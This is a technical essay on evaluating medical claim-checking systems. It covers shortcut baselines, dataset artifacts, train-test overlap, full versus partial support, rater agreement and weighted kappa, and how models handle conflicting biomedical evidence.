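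The pregnancy result is compatible with an accuracy anywhere from about one in three to almost four in five. It doesn't show that pregnancy questions are harder than interaction questions, because the two intervals overlap widely. Adding the development set, on which the system got 8 of 11 pregnancy questions right, gives 16 of 25 and a slightly narrower interval of 45% to 80%. However, Shao may have adjusted the rules while looking at the development items.

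Together, the seven types cover 101 of the 319 test items and 30 of the 32 errors, if each item belongs to only one type. The system was right on 70% of these 101 items and on 216 of the other 218 (99%). The overall accuracy of 90% therefore depends heavily on how many easy items the test set contains, and accuracy is likely to be closer to 70% in a service that mostly receives questions of the seven hard types.

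The row for indications almost certainly covers the same items as the row for PubMedQA in the table of sources. Both rows have a score of 16 of 31, and on the development set both have 29 items and an accuracy of 51.7%. If so, the low score could mean that the system handles questions about indications badly, or that it handles research abstracts badly whatever the question. These problems would need different repairs, and the data can't show which one the system needs.

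To separate the effect of claim type from that of source, an evaluator would need questions about indications that draw on drug labels and questions of other types that draw on abstracts. A table with claim types in the rows and sources in the columns would at least show which combinations are missing. In the full PubMedQA dataset, 55% of the answers are "yes", which Shao converts to "full", so the system's 52% accuracy on this source is probably no better than it would get by always answering "full".

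A pooled score can reverse the ranking of two systems. In *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts*, Deka and Singh (2026) tested models on 1,752 claims from five datasets: SciFact, HealthVer, PubMedQA, HealthFC and PUBHEALTH. PUBHEALTH, a collection of fact-checked news claims about public health, supplies 56% of the total. The table compares the macro-F1 of BioBERT, a small classifier that saw only the claim, with that of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model that also received passages from PubMed.

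| Source | Test claims | BioBERT, claim only | Qwen3.5-9B with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUBHEALTH | 974 | 0.513 | 0.356 |
| HealthVer | 510 | 0.542 | 0.450 |
| PubMedQA | 105 | 0.353 | 0.524 |
| SciFact | 90 | 0.423 | 0.615 |
| HealthFC | 73 | 0.445 | 0.437 |
| All | 1,752 | 0.560 | 0.431 |

BioBERT has the highest overall score but scores clearly below the best system on PubMedQA and SciFact, the two datasets built most directly on research abstracts. Anyone who used the overall score in the last row to choose a system for checking claims about studies would therefore choose the wrong one. BioBERT's pooled score is also higher than its score on any single source, which is possible because pooled macro-F1 is not an average of the scores for each source. BioBERT may be using a claim's wording to identify which dataset it comes from, which would help it predict the label because the datasets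 contain different shares of each label.

Larger samples per type help, but only to a limited extent. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 systems on 25 clinical scenarios, with 30 cases for each scenario. Average accuracy ranged from 37.1% on a severity score for pneumonia to 91.7% on whether end-of-life care matched the patient's goals. When two systems were compared on a single scenario, the one with lower overall accuracy did better 30% of the time. Fourteen of the 16 systems ranked first or tied for first on at least one scenario.

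Some of these reversals are noise. A system that gets 21 of 30 items right has an accuracy of 70%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% to 83%. If the expected accuracy is about 80%, an evaluator needs about 60 items per type for a margin of 10 points either way, and about 250 for a margin of 5 points, which is most of Shao's test set.

### How far the question type alone can go

A high score would mean little if the system could reach it without reading the passages, so Shao tested this with lookup tables built from the training set. The simplest table answers each type of question with the most common gold action for that type. If most pregnancy questions in the training set have the gold action "partial", the table answers "partial" to every pregnancy question in the test set. Other versions also look up the source.

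Shao also ran the complete system on scrambled inputs, with evidence or question types that belong to other items.

| Method | Correct of 319 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain thresholds, no question type | 176 | 55.2% |
| Lookup by question type | 285 | 89.3% |
| Lookup by source and claim type | 296 | 92.8% |
| Lookup by source and question type | 297 | 93.1% |
| Complete system | 287 | 90.0% |
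| Complete system, shuffled evidence | 258 | 80.9% |
| Complete system, shuffled question types | 149 | 46.7% |

The complete system was right on two more items than a table that never uses the evidence. When the table also used the source, it was right on ten more items than the system. Shao's 95% interval for the system's accuracy, 86.5% to 93.1%, includes the scores of all three tables, so we can't tell from this test set whether the system chooses actions better or worse than any of them.

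The evidence affects the score, but the question type affects it far more. The system gave 29 fewer correct answers (9 points) with passages from the wrong items, and 138 fewer (43 points) with the wrong question types. The second drop left it well below the score from always answering "full".

The way Shao made the gold labels helps explain this. They are weak labels, assigned by a rule that uses the source and claim type as well as the passages. The selector has fixed rules for question types and two for particular sources, so it uses much of the same information as the labelling rule. The pharmacist changed 27 of the 100 labels reviewed. A system may therefore score well against the original labels by repeating the labelling rule, even where the rule is wrong.

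Shao replies that these lookup-table controls only predict an action, whereas the system also selects claims, links them to passages and records scores that a person could inspect. A reader who sees "partial" may want to know which claim needs a condition and which passage supports that. Shao accepts that the tables would undermine a claim based on action accuracy alone.

The reply is a fair defence of the design, since a table of actions is no use to a doctor who wants to check an answer. But it also means the 90% is not evidence for the feature that makes the system valuable. That evidence would have to come from scores for the selected claims, which also need to be tested with the wrong passages. On the 78 test items with unseen sources, Shao's count of unsupported critical claims stayed at zero even when the evidence was shuffled.

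Better relation scores can still matter. Shao replaced the phrase-based scorer with two alternatives and kept the same selector. A learned scorer was 86.5% accurate, and a general model that judges whether one sentence follows from another was 66.1% accurate. A poor scorer can ruin the result, although a lookup table reaches it without a scorer.

### What unseen sources test

A system can also score well because its training data included the test passages. None of Shao's test questions appears word for word in the training set, but 241 of the 319 share a web address with a training item, and 169 (53%) have exactly the same evidence text as one. Shao therefore reports accuracy separately for the 78 items whose source and evidence are both new. It is 76.9%, compared with 90.0% on the whole test set.

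The mix of sources, rather than unfamiliar material, explains most of this apparent loss. All 209 openFDA items share an address with the training set, so none are among the 78 new items. Of the new items, 38 come from PubMed literature, 31 from PubMedQA and nine from FAERS. PubMedQA makes up 10% of the whole test set but 40% of the new items. The system got 44 of the 47 new items from the other two sources right, or 94%.

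The 78 items repeat the earlier comparison with lookup tables. The table for source and question type was right on 65 of them, the system on 60, and the system with shuffled evidence on 49. The items do not show how the system would handle an unseen drug label, which is perhaps the most important case for such a tool.

The same problem affects corrections for overlap in general. In Deka and Singh's merged test set, 588 of the 1,752 test items share their exact evidence text with a training item. Removing these and a few others lowered the average macro-F1 of the trained classifiers from 0.547 to 0.529, but it lowered the average for language models not trained on the dataset by more, from 0.394 to 0.356. Overlap with the training set can't have helped those models, so the removed items must have been easier for some other reason.

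It is cleaner to prevent the overlap before training. Reisle and colleagues put all claims from one article into the same part of the data, so no test article also appears in training, and they spread journals and claim types across the parts. Drug questions could be split the same way, with all items about one drug label kept together. A drop in accuracy would then be easier to attribute to the unfamiliar drug labels, because the test set would still contain the usual mix of sources and question types.

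### The empty field in SciFact

Question types and sources are fairly visible shortcuts. Kumar (2026), in *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, found another shortcut in the format of the data. Kumar trained three small language models and BioLinkBERT, a classifier for biomedical text, on 1,008 examples from SciFact. Each example paired a claim with the sentences that SciFact's annotators had marked as evidence. Claims labeled "not enough information" have no marked sentences, so the evidence field was empty for all 243 of them and for none of the 492 supported or 273 refuted claims.

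A model can therefore identify the "not enough information" label just by checking whether the field is empty. A rule that gives this label when the field is empty and "supports" otherwise would be right on 735 of the 1,008 examples (73%), with a macro-F1 of 0.59. All four trained models had an F1 of 100% on "not enough information" in the SciFact test set.

To find out what the models had learned, Kumar tested them on HealthVer, where claims with this label come with relevant but inconclusive evidence. Kumar also trained the models on 1,008 HealthVer examples and tested them on SciFact. The table gives F1 in percent for BioLinkBERT and for Mistral-7B, the best of the three language models on SciFact.

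| Model | Trained on | Tested on | Macro-F1 | Supported | Refuted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLinkBERT | SciFact | SciFact | 87.5 | 86.8 | 75.6 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-7B | SciFact | SciFact | 88.4 | 86.5 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| BioLinkBERT | SciFact | HealthVer | 31.5 | 53.5 | 40.9 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-7B | SciFact | HealthVer | 44.4 | 60.1 | 52.9 | 20.1 |
| BioLinkBERT | HealthVer | HealthVer | 62.4 | 62.7 | 47.7 | 76.6 |
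| Mistral-7B | HealthVer | HealthVer | 65.2 | 71.1 | 61.7 | 62.7 |
| BioLinkBERT | HealthVer | SciFact | 53.3 | 70.8 | 21.9 | 67.1 |
| Mistral-7B | HealthVer | SciFact | 69.3 | 77.8 | 55.7 | 74.3 |

The confusion matrix for BioLinkBERT shows the failure most clearly. After training on SciFact, the model labelled only one of the 727 HealthVer items without enough information correctly, calling 647 supported and 79 refuted. This flaw would be dangerous in practice because a search nearly always returns something, and the model would treat almost any relevant passage as support or refutation.

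Kumar argues that the failure occurs in only one direction, and that this rules out a general difference between the datasets as the cause. The results for Mistral-7B fit this argument well, but those for Qwen2.5-3B, another language model, fit it less well. Qwen2.5-3B's macro-F1 was 43.2 going from SciFact to HealthVer and only 37.9 in the other direction, although it was already weaker on HealthVer. Recognition of refuted claims also got worse in both directions, which an empty field can't explain.

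After training on HealthVer, Mistral-7B scores 74.3 on the SciFact items labelled as not having enough information. The evidence field is empty for these items, so the score does not show that the model can recognise inconclusive evidence. Its 62.7 on HealthVer is better evidence of that ability.

The shortcut can also change the ranking of models. Mistral-7B's macro-F1 is almost three points higher than the 85.6 of GPT-4o, which had no training on SciFact, but this lead comes entirely from the label with the empty field. On supported and refuted claims alone, GPT-4o's average F1 is 87 and Mistral-7B's is 83.

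A system should still withhold a verdict when it has no evidence, but GPT-4o sometimes fails to do so. For the claim that statins increase blood cholesterol, it answered "refutes" with an empty evidence field, presumably because its training data included the fact that statins lower cholesterol. The claim is false, but the task is to report what the evidence shows. Testing for this behaviour is useful if the evaluator reports the results separately from those on inconclusive passages.

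The flaw also comes partly from how Kumar prepared the data. SciFact links claims to abstracts, and a system that reads whole abstracts would not receive an empty field. Kumar also counts any output that matches none of the three labels as "not enough information", so a garbled answer is marked correct when that is the right label. Chatrath and colleagues avoid this by counting an unreadable verdict as wrong.

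### Controls for the evidence

A check for shortcuts is to hide the evidence and see how far the score falls. Deka and Singh did this with three kinds of trained classifier and with general language models that gave only a label:

| Input | Trained classifiers, macro-F1 | Language models, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 0.547 | 0.331 |
| Claim and passages retrieved from PubMed | 0.386 | 0.343 |
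| Claim and the dataset's own evidence | 0.692 | 0.648 |

Always answering "supported" would score 0.218, so most of the classifiers' performance came from the claim alone. Medical knowledge is unlikely to be the main reason for this, since the much larger language models did far worse with the same input. The classifiers had probably learned which topics and phrases go with which label in these datasets.

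The classifiers still gained 0.145 from the dataset's own evidence, so they did not rely on shortcuts alone. With passages from PubMed, their score fell to 0.386, below what they reached from the claim alone. Because the same kind of classifier did much better with the dataset's evidence, these results suggest that the main weakness was the retrieved passages rather than the classifiers' ability to judge medical evidence.

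Hiding the evidence only shows that a shortcut exists, while pair accuracy removes the shortcut from the score. *Overview of the NTCIR-19 SciClaimEval Task (2026)* uses this measure in a shared test for systems that check scientific claims against tables and figures. Many claims in the test appear twice, once with the original table or figure and once with an altered version that refutes the claim. The two versions often differ by a single cell. Pair accuracy counts a claim as correct only if the system gets both versions right.

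A system that uses only the claim must give both versions in a pair the same answer, so its ordinary accuracy on these pairs is 50% but its pair accuracy is zero. Random guessing between the two labels gives a pair accuracy of 25%.

Medical test sets could use the same method. The claim that veltorin is safe in pregnancy could be paired with a drug label that supports it and, separately, with one that advises against use. For Shao's four actions, each question would need versions of the evidence that call for different actions, such as a label with no restrictions, one with a dose limit and one with a warning. A lookup by question type and source would then fail on every set of versions. Someone with medical training would need to review the edits, since a small change to a drug label can contradict sentences elsewhere in the label and turn a clear refutation into conflicting evidence.

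## The boundary between full and partial support

One missing detail is enough to turn full support into partial support, so raters and models often confuse the two labels. Most of Shao's errors on PubMedQA were confusions of this sort. Counting partial support can also change a score greatly. In one recent test, a leading model backed 98% of its claims with quotations if partial support counted, but only 37% if it didn't.

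### From a claim to a quotation

These figures come from *Verifiable by Construction*, which tests whether a clinician could verify an answer just by reading the quotations attached to it. A language model wrote the study's 222 questions, three from each of 74 subsections of four US guidelines on heart disease prevention, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each set of three included a request for a fact, a short patient case and a question about how to discuss a decision with a patient.

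Fourteen models answered the questions from the same retrieved guideline sections, so differences in retrieval can't explain differences between them. The instructions asked for two or three sentences, with a short verbatim quotation after each claim. The evaluation then had four steps:

1. A language model picks out the sentences that make a checkable clinical claim.
2. A program checks whether each of these sentences has a citation.
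3. The program checks whether the quotation appears word for word in the cited section, apart from small differences in formatting or an ellipsis.
4. A judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the question, the claim and its quotations, and labels the support as full, partial, none or contradicted.

The table shows six of the models. Each percentage is a share of all the model's claims.

| Model | Claims | With a citation | With a verbatim quotation | At least partial support | Full support |
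|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 31.8% | 13.2% |

The last two models lose many claims early because their quotations are missing or inexact. Claude Opus 5 loses almost none until the last column, which excludes the 399 of its 658 claims that have only partial support. GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.6 percentage points if partial support counts and by 38.5 points if it doesn't.

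The figures vary with the run and the prompt. When the team repeated the whole test twice, Claude Opus 5 reached 43.4% and 43.2% full support, and GPT-5.4 reached 81.3% and 78.5%. The original prompt asked for a "short" passage. When the team asked instead for one that supports every point of the claim, full support rose to 54.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.2% for GPT-5.4, and quotations across all the models became about 27% longer.

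### One missing detail

In one answer, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should receive counselling about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks of pregnancy, to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia. This is a dangerous complication of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure. The attached quotation covers most of the sentence:

| Detail in the claim | In the quotation? |
|---|---|
| The patient should receive counselling about aspirin | yes |
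| The dose is 81 mg a day | yes |
| The purpose is to lower the risk of pre-eclampsia | yes |
| Treatment starts at 12 weeks | no |

The correct label is "partial" because only three of the four details have support. *Verifiable by Construction* counts a whole sentence as one claim. If an evaluator split this sentence into four claims, the answer would score 75% instead of 0% under a rule that counts only full support. The unsupported detail would still matter, because a clinician needs to know when to start the treatment.

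Longer sentences contain more details that can lack support. Claude Opus 5 had full support for 59% of its quoted claims with fewer than 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. It also wrote more long sentences than GPT-5.4. If its quoted claims had the same mix of lengths as GPT-5.4's, the share with full support would rise from 37.8% to about 44.5%. GPT-5.4's share is 76.9%, so sentence length explains only about a sixth of the gap.

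Across the 14 models, 3,145 quoted claims had partial support or none. The judge also recorded how each one fell short:

| Type of failure | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The claim adds something the quotation does not mention | 2,725 | 87% |
| The claim is worded more strongly, such as "should" for "may consider" | 293 | 9% |
| The claim covers a wider group of patients | 115 | 4% |
| The claim turns an association into a cause | 12 | 0.4% |

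If a claim added one detail and overstated another, the judge could record only the overstatement, so added details may be even more common than the table suggests. A system could repair most of these claims by cutting a detail or quoting more text, without changing the strength of the wording.

### Searching the text the model had read

An added detail could still be supported elsewhere in the guideline sections, because the models received whole sections but quoted only short fragments. To test this, the team gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash the question, the claim and all the sections, and asked it to copy passages that together support the whole claim. A program then confirmed that these passages appear in the guidelines.

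For Claude Opus 5, the search found support for 316 of the 345 partially supported claims with an added detail. Adding the 244 claims that already had full support brings the total to 560 of 658, or 85.1%. GPT-5.4's share rose from 75.6% to 92.7%, so the gap shrank from 38.5 percentage points to 7.6. Most of the original gap therefore came from how the models chose their quotations rather than from claims with no basis in the guidelines.

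The 85.1% is less certain than the 37.1%, because the same model labelled the support and ran the search, and the team reports no human check of the search results. A hospital that wants doctors to verify answers at a glance needs a high rate of full support from the quotations themselves, while the rate after the search is more relevant to a hospital mainly worried about invented advice.

The search can understate how many of a weaker model's claims the guidelines support, because it left out every claim that had no verbatim quotation to begin with. GPT-4.1-mini rose only from 13.2% to 29.3%, but the guidelines may well support many of the claims that were left out.

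### How far raters agree

All of these rates depend on how well the judge separates full from partial support. To test this, two annotators labelled 70 claims without seeing the judge's labels. The judge had labelled 30 of the claims fully supported, 30 partially supported and 10 neither. Kappa was 0.86 and 0.81 between the judge and each annotator, and 0.85 between the two annotators.

The annotators disagreed with the judge only when they thought its label was too low. Both confirmed all 30 "full" labels, but one raised four of the 30 "partial" labels to "full" and the other raised five. This is probably because the judge is instructed to give a claim less credit when it can't decide. If the same share of Claude Opus 5's partially supported claims deserve "full", its full-support rate would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%. This estimate is rough because it relies on 30 claims from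 several models.

The rate of full support also depends on which model is the judge. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, Claude Opus 5's rate was 37.8% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as judge, 38.9% with GPT-5-mini and 29.6% with Grok 4.3. GPT-5.4's rate was far higher with all three judges.

Agreement was much lower in the pharmacist review of Shao's weak labels, with a kappa of 0.50. The published counts are enough to rebuild the full table:

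| Weak label | Reviewed: full | Reviewed: partial | Reviewed: conflict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36 | 11 | 0 | 47 |
| Partial | 11 | 35 | 0 | 46 |
| Conflict | 2 | 3 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 49 | 49 | 2 | 100 |

Of the 27 disagreements, 22 are swaps between "full" and "partial", with 11 in each direction. These swaps cancel out in the totals, so the share of "full" labels barely changes, from 47% to 49%. But when the weak labels serve as an answer key, every disagreement counts as an error, so a system that agreed with the pharmacist on every item would score only 73%.

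The difference in kappa between the two studies has several possible causes. In *Verifiable by Construction*, raters only compare one sentence with a few short quotations. Shao's review started from official sources and required deciding whether a question deserves a direct or a conditional answer, which leaves more room for judgement. It also compared a person's labels with a rule's, whereas the annotators and the judge in the other study read the same text.

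The two annotators in *Verifiable by Construction* are also among its authors, so they probably knew exactly where the team wanted to set the boundary between full and partial support. Outside clinicians might agree less.

The fixed mix of 30, 30 and 10 claims doesn't seem to explain the high kappas. Reweighting the 70 claims to match the judge's labels across all 14 models gives kappas of about 0.88 and 0.85, slightly higher than the published values.

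### Human judges can be wrong about partial support

A much larger comparison comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of shared tests for search systems. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on answers to general web questions. The judges decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence.

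On 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages, the human judges worked without seeing GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed on 56% of the pairs, and the published totals imply a kappa of about 0.33. The table gives each combination as a share of all pairs, with some cells worked out from the totals:

| Human label | GPT-4o: full | GPT-4o: partial | GPT-4o: none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 30.4% | 8.9% | 1.5% |
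| Partial | 9.8% | 11.9% | 2.8% |
| None | 5.9% | 15.1% | 13.7% |

Swaps between "full" and "partial" make up 18.7% of the pairs, and those between "partial" and "none" make up 17.9%. "Partial" is hard to separate from both "full" and "none". When GPT-4o chose "partial", the human judges agreed only a third of the time and were more likely to choose "none". One reason is that GPT-4o sometimes chose "partial" for a passage that shared the sentence's theme but supported no part of it.

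On another 4,165 pairs, the human judges saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own. Agreement rose to 72%, with a kappa of about 0.57. Seeing the model's label may have influenced the judges, and these pairs came from different questions, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the labels were better.

Human labels can also be wrong. Thakur and colleagues asked another person to review 537 pairs on which GPT-4o and the first human judge had disagreed. On the pairs that the first judge had labelled without help, the new reader agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the first judge 31% of the time. Some human judges had missed a statement in the middle of a passage. Others had chosen "full" when the passage gave no support, perhaps because they relied on their own knowledge.

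The errors matter less for comparing systems than for judging single sentences. When the team averaged the scores for each submitted system, GPT-4o and the human judges ranked the systems similarly, with a rank correlation above 0.79 (1 means identical rankings). A developer could therefore use such a judge to compare systems, but a clinician should check any "partial" label before relying on it.

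### When experts see the same claim differently

Medical experts face the same problem. In *Decide less, communicate more*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five clinical experts to check health claims from Reddit against abstracts of randomised trials. For each claim, the experts saw the original post and ten abstracts. They could choose "supports", "partially supports", "inconclusive", "partially refutes", "refutes" or "no relevant abstracts".

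In the final round, which covered five claims, kappa was only 0.12 for the label based on the abstracts. It was −0.18 for a separate label based on the experts' own clinical opinion, meaning agreement was worse than chance. These low values came after several rounds of discussion and changes to the guidelines.

The kappa of 0.12 needs careful interpretation, because 20 of the 25 judgements were "no relevant abstracts" and all five experts chose that label for three of the claims. With so many identical labels, two experts would often agree by chance, and kappa discounts that agreement. The published figures imply raw agreement of about 70%, close to the 73% in Shao's review, where kappa was 0.50. Five claims are also too few for a precise estimate.

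The discussions between the experts are more informative. One post asked whether pineapple juice helps with sinus problems in people with cystic fibrosis. If the writer expected relief within a few days, one expert might see a small inaccuracy, since the juice may help slowly, while another might see a serious falsehood that could mislead patients. The experts often accepted each other's written explanations even when they chose different labels.

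Joseph and colleagues conclude that a checking system should explain the evidence in a dialogue and present different expert views instead of issuing a single verdict. This would help with vague posts like the one about pineapple juice, but an evaluator still needs labels to compare systems. The disagreement suggests that these labels would be better if annotators recorded how much of the claim the evidence supports separately from how harmful the inaccuracy is. An expert who worries more about harm then wouldn't have to express this by choosing a lower level of support.

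Difficult cases lower agreement further. Deka and Singh asked two biotechnology students and two language models to rate 100 outputs, a sample with extra difficult cases. At least three of the four raters agreed on the evidence-support rating for only 45% of the outputs.

### Weighted kappa

Plain kappa treats a swap between "full" and "partial" as just as bad as one between "full" and "none". Weighted kappa gives larger penalties to labels that are further apart. If the labels have an order and there are k of them, the quadratic version sets the penalty for choosing labels i and j to

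w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)².

With three labels, neighbours cost 0.25 and opposite ends cost 1. The score is then

weighted kappa = 1 − (total penalty observed / total penalty expected by chance).

The labels from *Verifiable by Construction* make a convenient example. This table compares the first annotator with the judge:

| Annotator | Judge: full | Judge: partial | Judge: neither | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
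| Full | 30 | 4 | 0 | 34 |
| Partial | 0 | 26 | 2 | 28 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 10 | 70 |

All six disagreements are between neighbouring labels, so the observed penalty is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5. The number of items expected by chance, calculated from the row and column totals as in plain kappa, is 34.0 in the four neighbouring cells and 8.3 in the two opposite corners. The expected penalty is therefore 34.0 × 0.25 + 8.3 × 1 = 16.8, and weighted kappa is 1 − 1.5/16.8 = 0.91, compared with 0.86 for plain kappa.

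The second annotator disagreed with the judge on eight claims, changing one of them from "neither" to "full". Weighting counts that change as heavily as four disagreements between adjacent labels, so it raises the kappa only from 0.81 to 0.83.

The same calculation gives a different picture of the other two studies:

| Comparison | Raw agreement | Kappa | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge and first annotator, *Verifiable by Construction* | 91% | 0.86 | 0.91 |
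| Weak labels and pharmacist review, Shao | 73% | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o and human judges, Thakur and colleagues | 56% | 0.33 | 0.51 |

Weighting barely changes Shao's result, even though most of the disagreements are between adjacent labels. Nearly all the items are "full" or "partial", so most disagreements expected by chance are also between adjacent labels, and the lower penalty reduces observed and expected disagreement by similar proportions. In the TREC data, the raters swapped "full" and "none" much less often than expected by chance, so the weighted score is much higher than the unweighted one.

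A paper should report both the weighted and unweighted versions, because the weighted one can hide errors between full and partial support, the boundary that matters most to readers. The penalties are also only a convention. If a system labels a dosing claim "full" when the passage gives a lower dose for kidney disease, the penalty is 0.25, but the error could do more harm than many with a penalty of 1.

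### Strict and lenient rates

A strict rate counts only full support, while a lenient rate also counts partial support. Another option is to give half credit for partial support, as Thakur and colleagues do. The choice has a large effect on the two models from the earlier comparison:

| Rule | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 37.1% | 75.6% | 38.5 points |
| Half credit | 67.4% | 86.9% | 19.5 points |
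| Lenient | 97.7% | 98.3% | 0.6 points |

A score that gives half credit for partial support doesn't show how many claims have full, partial or no support. A model with full support for 67.4% of its claims and no support for the other 32.6% would have the same score as Claude Opus 5. Reporting the strict and lenient rates together avoids this problem, because the difference between them is the share of claims with partial support.

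Some evaluations use both rules under different names. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) studies a test of long reports on computer science. The test's "citation precision" is the share of citations that give at least partial support to their claims, and its "citation recall" is the share of claims with full support from their citations. If every claim in a report had one citation that gave only partial support, the report would have 100% precision and 0% recall.

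*Med-V1*, a small model for checking medical claims against abstracts, keeps more detail by using a five-point scale from −2 (strong contradiction) to +2 (strong agreement), with 0 for neutral and ±1 for partial agreement or contradiction. The team applied it to about 57,000 statements in clinical guidelines, each with a single citation. It found strong agreement for 24.4% (the strict rate) and partial agreement for another 29.8%, which brings the lenient rate to 54.2%. The model read only titles and abstracts, so some of the missing details may appear in the full articles.

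People find the five-point scale hard to apply consistently. Three annotators with biomedical training labelled 100 pairs of claims and articles, then discussed their disagreements and settled on a consensus. The table compares this consensus with each annotator's first labels and with the labels used to train *Med-V1*, which came from a panel of language models:

| Source of the labels | Exact match on five points | Match after merging into three |
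|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 54% | 73% |
| Annotator 2 | 57% | 75% |
| Annotator 3 | 69% | 78% |
| Panel of models | 74% | 87% |

The last column merges the partial and strong labels on each side. This removes half of the panel's mismatches, so in those cases the panel had the right direction but the wrong strength. The comparison probably makes the panel look better than it is, because the sample included only pairs on which the models had reached a consensus.

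Merging labels can also create apparent errors. One test claim names four treatments as effective for post-traumatic stress disorder, but its source covers only two of them. *Med-V1* sensibly chose partial agreement, and the scoring rule then converted this to "support" and counted it as wrong because the gold label was "not enough information". When two reviewers examined 200 such errors from two versions of the model, they found 127 of the predictions acceptable. Some of those 127 cases involved other problems with the gold labels, but a test set with its own "partial" label would avoid cases like the treatment claim.

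### Why conflict does not fit on the scale

Ordered scoring works as long as the labels measure one thing, such as how much of the claim has support. "Conflicting" doesn't fit on that scale because it describes disagreement between sources. If one trial strongly supports the claim that veltorin prevents strokes and another strongly contradicts it, they score +2 and −2 on the five-point scale. Their average is 0, the same as for two trials that never counted strokes. *Med-V1* avoids this problem by judging one article at a time, but a system that combines its scores would have to address it.

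Putting "conflicting" somewhere else on the scale doesn't help. If it comes right after "partial", a swap between the two counts as a small error in weighted kappa, even though "partial" means the evidence supports the claim only under some condition and "conflicting" means studies disagree. If it comes at the far end, next to "refuted", it is scored as almost the opposite of support, even though one side of the evidence substantially supports the claim.

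The calculation for Shao's review placed "conflict" after "partial" in the order of labels. Giving every swap that involves "conflict" the full penalty of 1 lowers the weighted kappa from 0.51 to 0.48. The change is small because only seven of the 100 items ever had that label. It could be much larger in a test set with more disputed claims.

Krishna and colleagues measure the degree of support separately from conflict. Their judge scores each passage from 0 to 100 for how directly it supports the complete claim, and uses a separate label, "mixed evidence", for passages that contain both substantial support and substantial conflict. An evaluator could likewise score conflict detection as yes or no, then use weighted kappa only for the degree of support in the remaining items.

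## Recognising and handling conflicting evidence

A yes-or-no score for conflict measures whether a system detected that sources disagree. The system must also work out why they disagree, because the reason determines what it should tell the reader. If two studies differ because they enrolled different patients, the answer should say which patients each finding applies to. If nothing explains the difference, the system must either choose a side or report the dispute. Some researchers score the first as correct, and others the second.

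### Apparent and substantive conflict

*Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of disagreement. In an apparent conflict, findings look opposed, but the study conditions explain why each applies in its own setting. In a substantive conflict, the supplied abstracts don't reconcile the findings. A difference in method alone is not enough to classify a conflict as apparent.

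Their example of an apparent conflict involves oxidised LDL (oxLDL), a damaged form of the cholesterol-carrying particle, and cytochrome c, a protein that helps trigger cell death when it leaves the mitochondria. One study found that oxLDL increased cytochrome c release in human aortic muscle cells. Another found less movement of cytochrome c in monocytic cells, which resemble a type of white blood cell. Both findings can be correct, so a good answer names the cell type. The veltorin trials in younger and older patients are a similar case if age explains their results.

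The example of a substantive conflict concerns atrial natriuretic peptide (ANP), a heart hormone that lowers blood pressure, and renin, a kidney enzyme that helps raise it. Some studies of rat kidneys and kidney slices found that ANP stimulates renin, while other rat studies found that it inhibits renin. The benchmark's reference answer is that ANP inhibits renin.

However, study conditions might also explain this conflict. *Effects of atrial natriuretic factor on blood pressure and the renin-angiotensin-aldosterone system* (1986), a review, reports that the hormone strongly inhibits renin in intact animals, probably because the kidneys filter more blood and salt. When blood flow to the kidney is impaired, the hormone may stimulate renin slightly. A kidney slice in a dish filters no blood, so the lack of filtration could explain some of the opposing results. A reviewer who knew this could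 reasonably call the conflict apparent rather than real.

### How often models recognise each kind

Zhang, Ma and colleagues used a database of biomedical relationships to select pairs, such as a drug and a gene, with both positive and negative findings. They turned each pair into a question and attached two to four research abstracts. An AI agent then labelled 88,617 of these items. It labelled 51% as apparent conflicts, meaning that the study conditions explained the disagreement, and 10% as substantive conflicts.

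For the benchmark, two reviewers checked a sample of 5,000 items and kept those on which both confirmed the label, the reference answer and its support. A language model then filtered out further doubtful items, which left 3,602:

| Evidence state | Sampled | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | 1,500 | 1,440 | 96% |
| Apparent conflict | 1,500 | 901 | 60% |
| Substantive conflict | 1,500 | 780 | 52% |
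| Insufficient | 500 | 481 | 96% |

"Compatible" means the relevant findings agree or complement each other. The reviewers and the filter removed almost half of the proposed substantive conflicts, though some may have been removed because of a poor reference answer rather than a wrong label. Anyone training a system on the full set of 88,617 should therefore treat its conflict labels with caution.

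The benchmark gives eight language models three tasks. In the first, the model reads the question and abstracts, then names the evidence state. In the second, it writes an answer, and a judge checks whether the model responded as that state requires, for example by saying that evidence is missing. In the third, the judge checks whether the main conclusion agrees with the reference.

On the first task, mean recall across the eight models was 80.5% for compatible evidence and 76.7% for insufficient evidence, but only 47.8% for apparent conflict and 50.6% for substantive conflict. When the models misjudged conflicts, they tended to understate them. They called the evidence compatible in 29.7% of the apparent conflicts, and they labelled 34.9% of the substantive ones apparent.

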